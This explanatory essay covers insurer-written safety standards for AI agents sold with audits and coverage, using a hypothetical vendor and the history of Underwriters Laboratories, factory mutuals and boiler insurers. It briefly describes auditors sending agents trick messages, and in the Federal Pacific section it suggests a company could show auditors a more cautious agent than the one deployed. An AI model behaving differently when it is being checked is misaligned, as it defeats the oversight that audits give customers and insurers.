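# AI safety standards written by insurers and sold with audits and coverage

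## What the bundle is and why it appeared

An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that carries out instructions given in ordinary language with little or no human supervision. It might answer customers, move money or change code. A few startups now write safety standards for AI agents, have auditors check agents against them, and arrange insurance for the agents that pass. The standard, audit and insurance form a bundle when they come from one firm or a closely tied group of firms. The leading seller is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose standard is called AIUC-1. Its staff often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body that American fire insurers backed in the 1890s, as a model.

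### One agent's path through the bundle

Pellow and the sums in its story are invented. The company sells a customer-service agent that answers questions and grants refunds. A regional airline wants to buy the agent, but its lawyers ask who pays if the agent misleads a passenger. Air Canada once had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot made up, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A busier agent could repeat the error thousands of times. The usual contract would leave Pellow's customer with most of the bill. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

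Pellow goes to a firm that sells the bundle. The firm gives Pellow its standard, a written set of requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether Pellow meets them. One such requirement could be "A person approves every refund above $200, and the company keeps the record for a year." A requirement like "The agent shall be accurate" would be too vague to check.

Pellow then pays an auditor to read the company's records and send the agent messages designed to trick it into promising money. The auditor collects the same fee whether or not the agent later fails, and mainly risks its reputation. The agent passes, and Pellow receives a certificate that covers only this particular system.

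The next firm involved is the managing general agent (MGA), which designs and sells policies for an insurance company, usually for commission. In a bundle, the MGA may also have written the standard. It does the underwriting, deciding whether to insure Pellow, on what terms and at what price. It quotes $60,000 a year for a policy with a limit of $1 million, the most the policy will pay. Pellow must pay the first $50,000 of any claim. Under an exclusion, the policy will not pay for losses that begin with a fault in the underlying language model, which Pellow rents from a large AI developer.

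*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exclusion of this kind. The paper notes that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defective model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk. Trout works at AIUC. The many co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, and do not all endorse every claim.

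An insurance company, called the carrier, pays the claims on Pellow's policy. The carrier has bought protection from a reinsurer, which insures carriers against part of their losses. This reinsurer receives half of the premium and covers half of every loss.

In March, Pellow's engineers rewrite the agent's instructions. Over one weekend, the agent promises $150 refunds to 3,000 passengers whose tickets do not allow them. The airline honors the promises and demands $450,000 from Pellow. Pellow had accepted liability up to $1 million in the contract because it was insured for that amount. Pellow pays $50,000, and the carrier and the reinsurer pay $200,000 each. The MGA and the auditor pay nothing, though a carrier may drop an MGA whose policies keep losing money.

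Before paying, the carrier investigates whether the new instructions or the rented model caused the error, because Pellow would have to pay the whole bill itself if the model were at fault. The investigators can find out only because the standard required Pellow to keep detailed logs. They then report their finding to the standard's author, who adds a requirement to the next edition that companies repeat the refund tests after every change to an agent's instructions.

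That feedback from claims to rules could allow insurance to improve safety as well as compensate for harm, and medicine offers a precedent. In the Closed Claims Project, American anesthesiologists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong, and published better practices. Doctors who adopted them got premium reductions of 15 to 25%. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit the project and similar insurer efforts as a major driver of the decline.

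### Silent coverage and the exclusions

Until recently, a business could hope that its ordinary insurance would pay for a loss involving AI, because nothing in the policy excluded it. Insurers call it "silent coverage" when a policy that never mentions AI covers an AI loss. Trout and colleagues put over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. AIUC has an interest in the figure because it sells the alternative, but others describe the same problem. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

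When a policy does not mention AI, the insurer carries a risk it never charged for, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Old Policies for New Technology*. The business may not learn that the insurer reads the policy differently until it files a claim, or it may wrongly assume that it has no cover and never file one.

About twenty years ago, insurers realized that their standard policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced, so they added exclusions and began selling cyber insurance separately. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI, and gives an example of why underwriters are worried. A badly calibrated vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

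Most American carriers base their commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against outsiders' claims for injury or damage, on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published generative AI exclusions that carriers can choose to add to their policies from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the coverage that businesses buy for their products and finished work.

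The exclusions are worded broadly. They define generative AI as essentially any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents. A claim need only "arise out of" such a system to be excluded. A contractor who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose coverage for a later claim on that job, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

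By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed with state regulators to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. CSIS also lists Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions during 2026. Berkley's wording went furthest, barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough to void the coverage.

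State regulators rarely refuse insurers' requests. CSIS cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of those from large insurers. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the filing-analysis company Insuraviews found an approval rate of about 41% between January and late April, and a refusal rate below 1%. The approval rates probably differ because the two counts treat pending requests differently.

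The number of businesses that have actually lost coverage is much harder to determine. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions through July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. But one insurer operating in many states can produce many filings. An insurer may also file a form and not use it; AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. In July even Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

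By late 2026 insurers were excluding AI from more policies, but it was unclear how widely. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes exclusions entering renewals for general liability, professional and cyber policies, although *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* (Maschke, Nelson and Simek) found that cyber insurers were not adding them. In November Erin Kenneally, whose company hopes to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding coverage for it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions would cause confusion and pointed to "very limited claim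 activity to date."

Exclusions create a market for affirmative coverage, which explicitly covers AI losses. According to Rosanes, as of August no "admitted" insurer (one licensed by a state that also reviews its policy forms) offered a replacement for the coverage the ISO forms removed. Specialty insurers did sell some affirmative coverage, with limits that CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insuraviews expects some future exclusions to exempt AI use that a company discloses and opens to audit. If so, companies might need a certificate to keep their ordinary coverage.

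Still, the exclusions explain only part of the demand. Pellow's agent injured nobody and broke nothing, so the ISO forms would not have applied to the airline's claim. A technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers a technology company's professional mistakes, would normally have paid it. Big "I" reports that Testudo, a startup selling AI liability insurance, initially declined to cover AI vendors for this reason. The certificate may be worth more to a company like Pellow as a way to reassure customers. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% wanted coverage tailored to AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers did not commit them to paying.

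### Why an insurer might want a good standard

An underwriter who cannot see how a company uses AI faces the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. An insured company might skip a week of testing before an update because the insurer would pay for most of the damage. Making the company bear the first $50,000 of a loss helps a little, but making the tests a condition of coverage helps more, provided someone checks that they were done.

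Adverse selection arises before anyone signs a contract. Suppose a careful vendor has expected losses of $20,000 a year and a careless one $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average, $60,000. The careful vendor would pay three times its expected losses, so it declines. With only the careless vendor left, the insurer must raise its price to $100,000 or stop selling. An audit that separates the two vendors would let the insurer offer each a price close to its own risk.

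Trout and colleagues make the economic case for tying a safety standard to an insurance policy. They argue that insurers have reason to find out which safeguards work because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas ordinary auditors have no financial stake in the risks they assess. Insurers also have some reason to avoid pointless requirements, which drive customers away.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A financial stake in losses makes a good standard possible but not likely, because an insurer has cheaper ways to protect itself. It can raise the premium, lower the limit or exclude the risk, as many carriers are doing. It also cares only about losses that it must pay. With a $1 million limit, a $50 million disaster costs Pellow's carrier no more than a $1 million one. A good standard also helps competitors that did not pay to develop it. And audits put buyers off. Big "I"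 said Testudo's policy would come without "invasive, time-consuming audits." Cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature, and according to CSIS it never developed a way to verify customers' security that would have let underwriters control risk as well as price it.

### Entry criteria and the four questions

The same incentives matter outside the insurance market. Suppose several AI developers form a coalition to follow common safety rules and share some benefit, such as research or access to customers. If a company can join by making a pledge that it drafts, interprets and can change itself, the coalition's entry criterion will exclude almost no one.

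An insurer might be a more credible gatekeeper because it is a separate company, has to put its conditions into a contract, and loses money if a company it insures causes a covered loss. But insurers accept risk for a price, so a reckless developer might still get a policy with a high premium, a low limit and many exclusions. A coalition would therefore have to specify what coverage counts.

Whether any bundle could do this job depends on four questions, which apply equally to the historical cases and to the companies selling bundles now.

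- Who writes the rules? In Pellow's case it was the firm selling the bundle, which earns more when more companies pass.
- Who tests? Pellow paid its own auditor. A tester whom the carrier employs would have different reasons to be strict or lenient.
- Who pays when a certified product fails? The carrier and the reinsurer paid most of Pellow's claim. The contract capped Pellow's liability at $1 million, so the airline would have borne any loss beyond that. The standard's author would have owed nothing at any point.
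- What does a refused company lose? Pellow could have looked for an insurer that asks for no audit, or for a less cautious customer. If every airline demanded the certificate, or the law did, a refusal could have put it out of business.

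## Underwriters Laboratories: a testing laboratory backed by fire insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which AIUC's staff often cite as a model, tests products against written safety standards and lets manufacturers label those that pass. It grew out of fire insurers' efforts to understand electricity.

### From the Chicago fair to a national laboratory

In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, the fair Chicago was about to host. Builders were running miles of untried wiring past walls of plaster and jute, in a city that had burned in 1871. The local insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer at the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. Merrill inspected the wiring and fire alarms, and the insurers covered the fair partly because of his findings, according to UL's authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

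Merrill had already suggested a testing laboratory to the Boston insurers, who said no. In Chicago he set one up above the horses in a fire patrol station, with a helper, a clerk and about $350 worth of equipment. On March 24, 1894, he signed his first test report, on a brand of asbestos paper that would not burn but absorbed water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation.

Accounts differ on who founded the laboratory. Trout and colleagues write that insurers did. *Our History*, published by UL Research Institutes, one of UL's present-day successors, credits Merrill and mentions only "modest support" from two insurers' associations. The older evidence mostly supports the view that insurers founded it. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a history copyrighted by UL with an introduction by Merrill, attributes UL's creation to the insurance companies' "pure self-interest." Merrill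 was the Chicago insurers' electrician, and he opened the laboratory because his work for them required tests. The idea was his, but the insurers paid for the work, with some backing from electrical manufacturers.

Other hazards soon followed, including generators for acetylene, a gas that people burned for light. The generators kept exploding, and testers in different cities published conflicting reports about them. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, concentrated the testing in Chicago. A shared laboratory saved each insurer the cost of its own tests and gave manufacturers one set of test results.

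In November 1901 Illinois chartered the laboratory as Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. The charter allowed it to test appliances and to make contracts with manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations." In 1903 the National Board paid for a fireproof building. UL wrote its first standard that year, for tin-clad fire doors and shutters, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* (Wernick 2018).

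### How a product won and kept its label

UL published a list of approved products in 1898, but the label service, which added regular factory inspections, came later. Brearley dates it to 1906, but Merrill said in a May 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), that it had begun nine years earlier, which would be 1905. The speech is older than Brearley's account, and Wernick also dates UL's first label for a fire extinguisher to 1905.

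Around 1920, a company that wanted the UL label for an electric switch first sent UL a description, and UL told it how many samples to submit. UL's engineers often pointed out weaknesses at this stage so that the company could fix them. Then they tried to break the switch. They put one batch of switches through 6,000 operations. Safes had to survive a three-story drop while red-hot. The tests covered improbable conditions as well as ordinary ones, because some buyers would be careless. In 1916, testing took a month on average, and about half of the products passed.

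UL's engineers sent their test report to a council of outside experts, and UL awarded a label only if the council accepted the report's conclusions. By 1922 the electrical council had 48 members. Many council members were prominent insurance underwriters, so people whose companies paid for fires could block the label for a weak product.

UL then sent an engineer to the factory to check that the company could make the switch in quantity. It appointed a local inspector and wrote a handbook that prescribed every check the inspector would make, with a copy for the manufacturer. The company received its first labels only after the inspector had examined the first lot of switches.

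To keep the label, the manufacturer had to accept regular visits from inspectors, some of them unannounced. It could not change the switch, even to improve it, or make it at another factory without consulting UL. For fire hose, the inspector watched a pressure test of every 50-foot length.

Merrill thought the factory visits mattered more than the laboratory work. He told his audience in 1914 that a test of one sample could not show what a factory would go on to produce. By then his inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, and 60% of UL's work took place outside the laboratory. Brearley describes a manufacturer with twelve plants in the label service who thought the visits unnecessary because his own rules were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that several plants were ignoring those rules and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He needed three years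 to correct the problems. Brearley does not name the company, and UL had an interest in the story, but it shows the kind of defect that only repeated inspection can find.

UL also checked how some products aged. Each year it took 4,000 to 5,000 sprinkler heads out of buildings where they had been installed for months or years, and tested them for free. It reported the results to the owner, the insurers' inspection department and the manufacturer. UL could therefore learn of corrosion or clogging in a design before a fire, rather than from insurance claims after a loss.

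### Why an optional label mattered

The label first became valuable because insurers substantially cut premiums for buildings with approved automatic sprinklers. By 1923, inventors had submitted hundreds of designs, and UL had listed about fifteen. A factory owner who bought an unlisted design would have kept paying the higher premium.

Dealers then began to ask for UL's approval themselves. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, electrical dealers paid $10 per hundred for receptacles that the auctioneer said were approved. When the buyer found they were not on UL's list, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was $4. By that year UL was issuing about 50 million labels a month, as many as it had issued in all of 1915.

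Merrill argued that the label also protected manufacturers from having to lower their quality to match a cheaper rival, because buyers could now tell good products from bad ones. Fire hose had been a notorious problem. In a 1908 fire that killed three firemen at New York's Parker Building, 42 lengths of hose burst. Buyers of hose, many of them city governments, had no easy way to recognize rotten hose until UL set a standard and put a dated label on each length that met it. The label worked only if buyers checked for it. A Pennsylvania cement plant ordered UL-inspected hose but never looked for the labels, and the dealer's worthless substitute burst at the plant's first fire.

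Building codes gave the label legal force. In 1914 UL agreed with the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which Merrill had previously led, that UL alone would judge whether a device was suitable and that all three would cooperate on rules for installing it. The most important of these rules are in the National Electrical Code, which the NFPA publishes. The code is a model that becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. It requires many kinds of equipment to be "listed" by a testing organization that the local authority accepts.

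A local inspector can then refuse to approve a building that contains unlisted equipment. According to a second entry in the same encyclopedia, only a government authority, not UL, can approve or reject a product, but authorities often require a test by UL or another laboratory first. Trout and colleagues write that regulations and court decisions also came to rely on UL's standards.

Refusals by UL therefore became more damaging to manufacturers over time. At first, a manufacturer's customers might miss an insurance discount. Later, dealers might pay less for the product or decline to stock it, and eventually an electrician might be unable to install it legally. This legal barrier depended on governments, and it came only after UL had built a record that code writers and inspectors trusted.

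### Who paid, and who owns UL now

In 1895 UL's predecessor ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, to which insurers contributed. Manufacturers gradually took over the cost by paying fees for tests and inspections, and UL separated its finances from the National Board in 1917. Wernick's account implies that the separation happened in 1916, but it also dates UL's London office to 1916, and Merrill's speech shows that the office was open by 1914.

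Both sides had reasons to separate. An official of the National Board worried that UL's decisions would draw the insurers into lawsuits, and mentioned disputes over wire and hose. Merrill wanted outsiders to see UL as independent of the insurers. He also objected to press notices that exaggerated the insurers' contributions, which he put at a quarter of a million dollars in total.

From then on UL used the "issuer pays" model, in which the company that wants a certificate pays the organization that decides whether to grant it. UL charged for a test whether or not the product passed, which reduced its incentive to pass products. But it also charged manufacturers for follow-up inspections, which only products that passed needed, so it still earned more from a pass than from a failure. Manufacturers also tried to win over the staff directly. One was so pleased with his result that he gave four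 engineers a thousand-dollar watch each. The engineers handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back.

UL reincorporated as a nonprofit in 1936. It dominated American product testing for decades, so a manufacturer who disliked its verdict had few alternatives. That changed in 1988, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, set up a program to recognize competing laboratories, which can test products against standards that UL wrote. Competition can shorten delays and lower fees, but it also lets manufacturers look for the most lenient laboratory. To limit this, OSHA requires laboratories to show that they are competent and independent of the manufacturers they serve.

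Three organizations now do UL's work. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, studies hazards. UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes the standards. UL Solutions, a commercial company, sells testing and certification, and its shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares in the initial public offering and kept control of the company. The separation is incomplete because the nonprofit that writes the standards gains when the company that sells tests against them becomes more valuable.

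### Did UL's standards save lives?

Brearley claimed that UL saved thousands of lives a year but gave no calculation. Trout and colleagues also say that UL's standards save lives, but they give an example that is easier to check, the arc-fault circuit interrupter. This device detects the erratic current of an electric arc, which a damaged wire can produce, and shuts off the circuit before the arc starts a fire. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by federal engineers that such devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires, and note that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

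The dates do not fit the argument well. Trout and colleagues say UL introduced the standard in late 1996, but UL (2001) gives February 1999. The National Electrical Code included the devices in its 1999 edition, but the requirement for bedroom circuits did not take effect until January 2002, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The requirement applied to new construction, so most American homes were unaffected for years.

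The American Society of Home Inspectors attached the NFPA's annual estimates to a statement on home inspections in Rhode Island (ASHI, 2024).

| Year | Home fires involving electrical failure | Deaths | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 75,000 | 471 | |
| 1996 | 63,400 | 593 | |
| 1998 | 57,900 | 479 | |
| 1999 | 46,000 | 387 | New fire-reporting system; UL publishes its arc-fault standard |
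| 2002 | 54,300 | 278 | Code requirement takes effect for new bedroom circuits |
| 2012 | 40,900 | 359 | Reporting rules change again |
| 2016 | 45,300 | 480 | |

The estimate had already fallen to 46,000 in 1999, three years before the code required any devices. Much of that sudden drop probably came from the new reporting system. The NFPA calls its figures for 1999 to 2001 "highly uncertain" because few fire departments had joined the system. For a related category, fires involving wiring and lighting equipment, NFPA's *Home Electrical Distribution or Lighting Fires* (2008) found that the count settled at about half its earlier level after the change, a much larger fall than if the previous trend had continued. A comparison of 1996 with 2019 spans the change in reporting systems.

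Starting the comparison in 2002 avoids the worst of the problem. Electrical fires fell by about 17% from 2002 to 2016, but the 2012 rule change affects the later figures. Campbell (2017), in *Electrical Fires*, an NFPA report, warned about that change and found that the long decline had largely stopped. U.S. Fire Administration data show electrical fires in residential buildings rising by 11% between 2012 and 2021, while more homes were getting the devices.

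Even an accurately measured decline would not isolate the standard's effect, because fires were falling for other reasons. Electrical fires fell by 23% between 1980 and 1998, before the standard existed. Home fires of all kinds fell by 51% between 1980 and 2017, according to NFPA's *Home Structure Fires*, while electrical fires fell by only about 40% over nearly the same period. Newer wiring, safer appliances and changes in how people heat their homes could all have contributed.

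The death figures support a claim about saving lives even less. Estimated deaths rose from 278 in 2002 to 639 in 2003, so averages over several years are more reliable than single years. Electrical News' *U.S. Sees Significant Drop in Home Electrical Fires and Related Deaths/Injuries*, a trade announcement that partly credits the devices, reports that electrical fires were 31% lower in 2015–2019 than in 1980–1984, but deaths were only 9% lower.

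None of this shows that the devices fail. Arcing supplied the heat in 61% of home electrical fires between 2012 and 2016, so a device that stops arcs could prevent many fires. A convincing estimate of their effect would compare similar homes with and without the devices, or places that adopted the code requirement in different years. It would also have to separate UL's contribution from those of the inventors and the code writers.

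UL's own history says that its early work, along with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material resisted fire well and probably saved lives, but its fibers later proved deadly when inhaled. Fire insurers had set up the laboratory to reduce fires, and they did not pay for lung disease. An insurer's standard for AI agents could likewise neglect harms that the insurer does not cover.

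### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker should cut off the current when a circuit carries too much, before the wires overheat. Federal Pacific Electric sold a line of breakers called Stab-Lok, which carried UL labels and went into millions of American homes. Reliance Electric, an Exxon subsidiary, bought the company in 1979. In June 1980, Reliance told the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements.

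The regulator's own testing confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests (CPSC, 1983). These tests check that a breaker carries its rated current and shuts off within a set time under an overload. Reliance argued that the failures posed no danger in ordinary homes, and the regulator's staff lacked the data to accept or refute that. Getting the data would have cost several million dollars, and the regulator's budget for the year was $34 million, so it closed the case without deciding whether the breakers were safe.

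New Jersey's Superior Court later found that Federal Pacific had broken the state's consumer fraud law by cheating on tests to get UL's approval for its breakers. ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005) describes the finding, based on a notice from the court to homeowners in a class action. Reliance had already conceded in a 1982 securities filing that Federal Pacific used "deceptive and improper practices" to obtain the label, as quoted in LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018).

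Aronstein, an engineer and critic of the breakers, writes in *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2007) that Federal Pacific kept cheating after its breakers received the UL label, using fraudulent tests to keep the listing and putting labels on defective breakers itself. If so, the fraud defeated the follow-up inspections, the part of the system that Merrill valued most. The regulator learned of the problem from Federal Pacific's new owner. An AI company could cheat in a similar way by giving its auditor a more cautious version of an agent than the one its customers use.

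The defendants in the New Jersey case were Federal Pacific and Reliance, not UL, according to the court's notice reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. Under the 2008 settlement, New Jersey homeowners who were the original owners of a Stab-Lok panel received $500 each. Neither the regulator's statement nor the court's finding of fraud establishes how many fires the breakers caused.

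### Where the comparison with AI bundles breaks down

UL never sold insurance. It supplied its findings to many competing insurers and earned no commission on their policies. When an AI safety standard is sold with audits and coverage, the firm that writes the standard may also earn a commission on each policy it sells. That commission would give the firm a reason, which UL did not have, to pass a doubtful applicant. UL's fees from manufacturers also created a conflict of interest, but they did not depend on whether anyone bought insurance.

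The difference also makes UL weaker evidence for the economic case for bundles, which assumes that whoever pays for losses will write good rules. UL did not pay for fires. Its insurer backers did, but they stopped funding it in 1917, and afterward they influenced it mainly through the councils and by deciding which products earned a discount. UL's history shows that insurers can help create a laboratory and make its label matter, but not that an insurer will write a good standard because its own money is at stake. The factory mutuals and the Hartford boiler insurer are a better test of that idea because they inspected the same property they insured.

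AI agents also change much faster than appliances. UL began studying arc-fault technology by 1995 and published the standard in 1999, and the code requirement took effect in 2002. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and often started fires, but UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakest on pace. They estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. AIUC updates its AIUC-1 standard every quarter for this reason, but frequent updates solve only part of the problem. UL's method depended on a product that stayed the same. Its inspectors checked whether the ten-thousandth switch matched the sample that had passed, and the manufacturer had to consult UL before changing anything. Copies of an AI agent can be identical, but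 the company may rewrite the agent's instructions, as Pellow's engineers might have done, and thousands of customers could be using a different product within a few days.

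## Factory mutuals and the Hartford boiler insurer: inspection and coverage under one roof

The factory mutuals and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, both older than UL, wrote safety rules, sent their own inspectors to check on customers, and paid claims when losses still occurred. UL tested products but did not pay claims. The factory mutuals began insuring New England mills against fire in 1835, and Hartford began insuring boilers against explosion in 1866.

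### Mill owners who insured one another

In 1835, insurers were raising premiums for all mill owners, regardless of their loss records, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woolen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, had installed fire doors and other protection, and he asked his insurer for a lower price. The insurer refused, so Allen and other owners who had protected their mills formed a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

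The new company accepted only well-protected factories and charged less than other insurers, according to RPS Online's *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. A single mutual could not survive the loss of an entire factory, so Allen started a second in 1848. Others followed, and they divided the insurance on large mills among themselves. Each member paid a premium in advance and got back whatever was left after losses and expenses. If the money ran out, the mutual could demand more, at one point up to five times the premium, so one member's carelessness could cost all the others.

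The fullest account is Atkinson's *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, when the mutuals' officers inspected each mill only about once a year, usually just before the policy expired. They had no tables showing which kinds of mill lost the most money, and relied on the memories of two colleagues. Atkinson canceled policies on mills he could not bring up to standard and arranged quarterly inspections, whose cost the mutuals shared. When he sorted his company's past losses into ten classes of mill, he found that losses had used up over 60% of the premiums in one class and only 10% in another.

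Atkinson also sorted the fires by cause. Broken lanterns came first. His staff could not find a safe lantern in any mill, so they spent five years developing a cheap, safe one with a manufacturer. Some roof fires began when rats' nests made of oily rags ignited by themselves in a hollow space under the eaves, so the mutuals had that space opened up. Other fires started at overheated bearings. One lubricating oil lost 24% of its volume to evaporation in ten hours at 140 degrees, filling the room with flammable vapor. Atkinson told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member against using them. The makers threatened to sue, but a year later he could not find any of the bad oil on the market, even for an experiment.

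Automatic sprinklers were harder to impose. Some of Atkinson's fellow insurers doubted that they would work, and two opposed them. He made them a condition of insurance anyway, and equipping all the mills took twenty years. The mutuals' largest single loss shows why he insisted. They had renewed the policies on a group of mills on condition that the owner extend the sprinklers to the engine room and the weaving rooms. About six weeks before the work was due to finish, a fire started in the engine's wooden casing and destroyed the mills. Atkinson's company lost less than its usual share because it had reduced its coverage until the sprinklers were in place.

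The mutuals sometimes changed their coverage instead of making a rule. Soft coal, for example, sometimes caught fire in the mill yard, and only one variety had never done so. Requiring that variety would have given its owners a monopoly, so the mutuals stopped insuring coal against its own combustion but still covered the buildings it endangered.

The mutuals also had to check products. Makers of bad fire hose advised mill owners to hang it up "in order to satisfy the insurance inspectors." The mutuals tested hose, pumps and other equipment in their own laboratory and gave members lists of trustworthy makers. FM Global's *Road to Resilience* dates the first testing facilities to 1884 and describes a research campus that now studies hazards such as warehouses full of lithium-ion batteries. The company, now called FM, still insures factories, and its FM Approvals unit certifies sprinklers and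 other products. Manufacturers pay for those tests, as they do at UL, but if an approved sprinkler fails in a building that FM insures, FM may have to pay for the fire damage.

### How Hartford sold inspection with a policy

Boiler inspection began in Britain. In the 1850s steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. An insurer that combined inspection with coverage followed in 1859. Hartford brought the combination to the United States, where a boiler had exploded almost every four days during the 1850s, according to Munich Re, which now owns the company.

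A. D. Risteen, who worked for Hartford, explained the business in a chapter that Zartman (1909) reprinted in *Yale Readings in Insurance*. After an agent had agreed on terms with a boiler's owner, an inspector crawled inside the cold boiler, measured it and answered about 75 questions on its condition. A chief inspector then calculated the highest safe pressure from the measurements. If either man found a serious fault, Hartford would not issue a policy until the owner had repaired it and the inspector had returned to check the repair.

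Hartford usually inspected an insured boiler four times a year. At least one visit was a full examination, for which the owner emptied the boiler. The inspector made the other visits without warning, to see how the staff ran the boiler on an ordinary day. On one such visit to a Massachusetts cotton mill, the inspector found nobody in the boiler room and heard steam escaping. The end plate of one boiler was bulging, and the boiler would probably have burst within minutes if he had not removed the fire from under it.

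Hartford could cancel the policy of an owner who ignored an inspector's advice. If the boiler later exploded, the injured could also sue the owner for negligence and cite the inspector's written warning.

Risteen insisted that Hartford would not insure a boiler whose safety it doubted at any price, whereas an ordinary insurer might have kept the customer and charged more. Hartford generally charged 1% of the sum insured for three years of coverage, so a $5,000 policy cost $50. About $5 went to claims, $5 to profit, and the other $40 to finding customers and inspecting their boilers. Around 1916, Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection alone took about half of boiler insurers' premiums.

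Fitch's formula for a fair premium gives inspection similar weight:

Premium = 2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L

Here M is the insurance in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers, and L adjusts for the cost of inspecting in different regions. For one boiler insured for $5,000, the formula gives $35.50 before the regional adjustment. Of that, $10.50 covers losses and $25 pays for inspection and overheads. Pellow, by contrast, paid separately for its audit.

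Hartford's engineers also drew up plans and specifications for customers' new boilers, usually for free, and analyzed water that was damaging old ones. In the 1910s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a national boiler code, which states and cities could adopt as law. Engineers from boiler insurers, including Hartford, helped write it alongside manufacturers and users, so the code was not Hartford's own standard. Where governments adopted it, even uninsured owners had to follow it.

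### Safer customers or better inspection?

A low loss rate among insured mills does not prove that insurance made them safer. If careful mills have a 1% chance of burning each year and careless mills have a 10% chance, a mutual that accepts only the careful ones will have one-tenth the fire rate of the mills it refuses, even if it prevents no fires.

The factory mutuals selected their members carefully. They avoided crowded city districts, where a neighbor's fire could spread to a member's building. Atkinson wanted to be as sure of a mill's managers as of the mill itself. Members who tried to inflate a claim could not renew. By 1900 the mutuals covered about $1 billion of property, only around 4% of the country's fire insurance.

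Between 1850 and 1900 the mutuals never had to ask members for extra money, probably in large part because they were selective about what they insured. Ordinary insurers suffered badly over the same years, according to the historian Baranoff. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of them, and policyholders there recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. The Boston fire a year later bankrupted 32 more. Both fires destroyed dense commercial districts of the kind the mutuals refused to insure.

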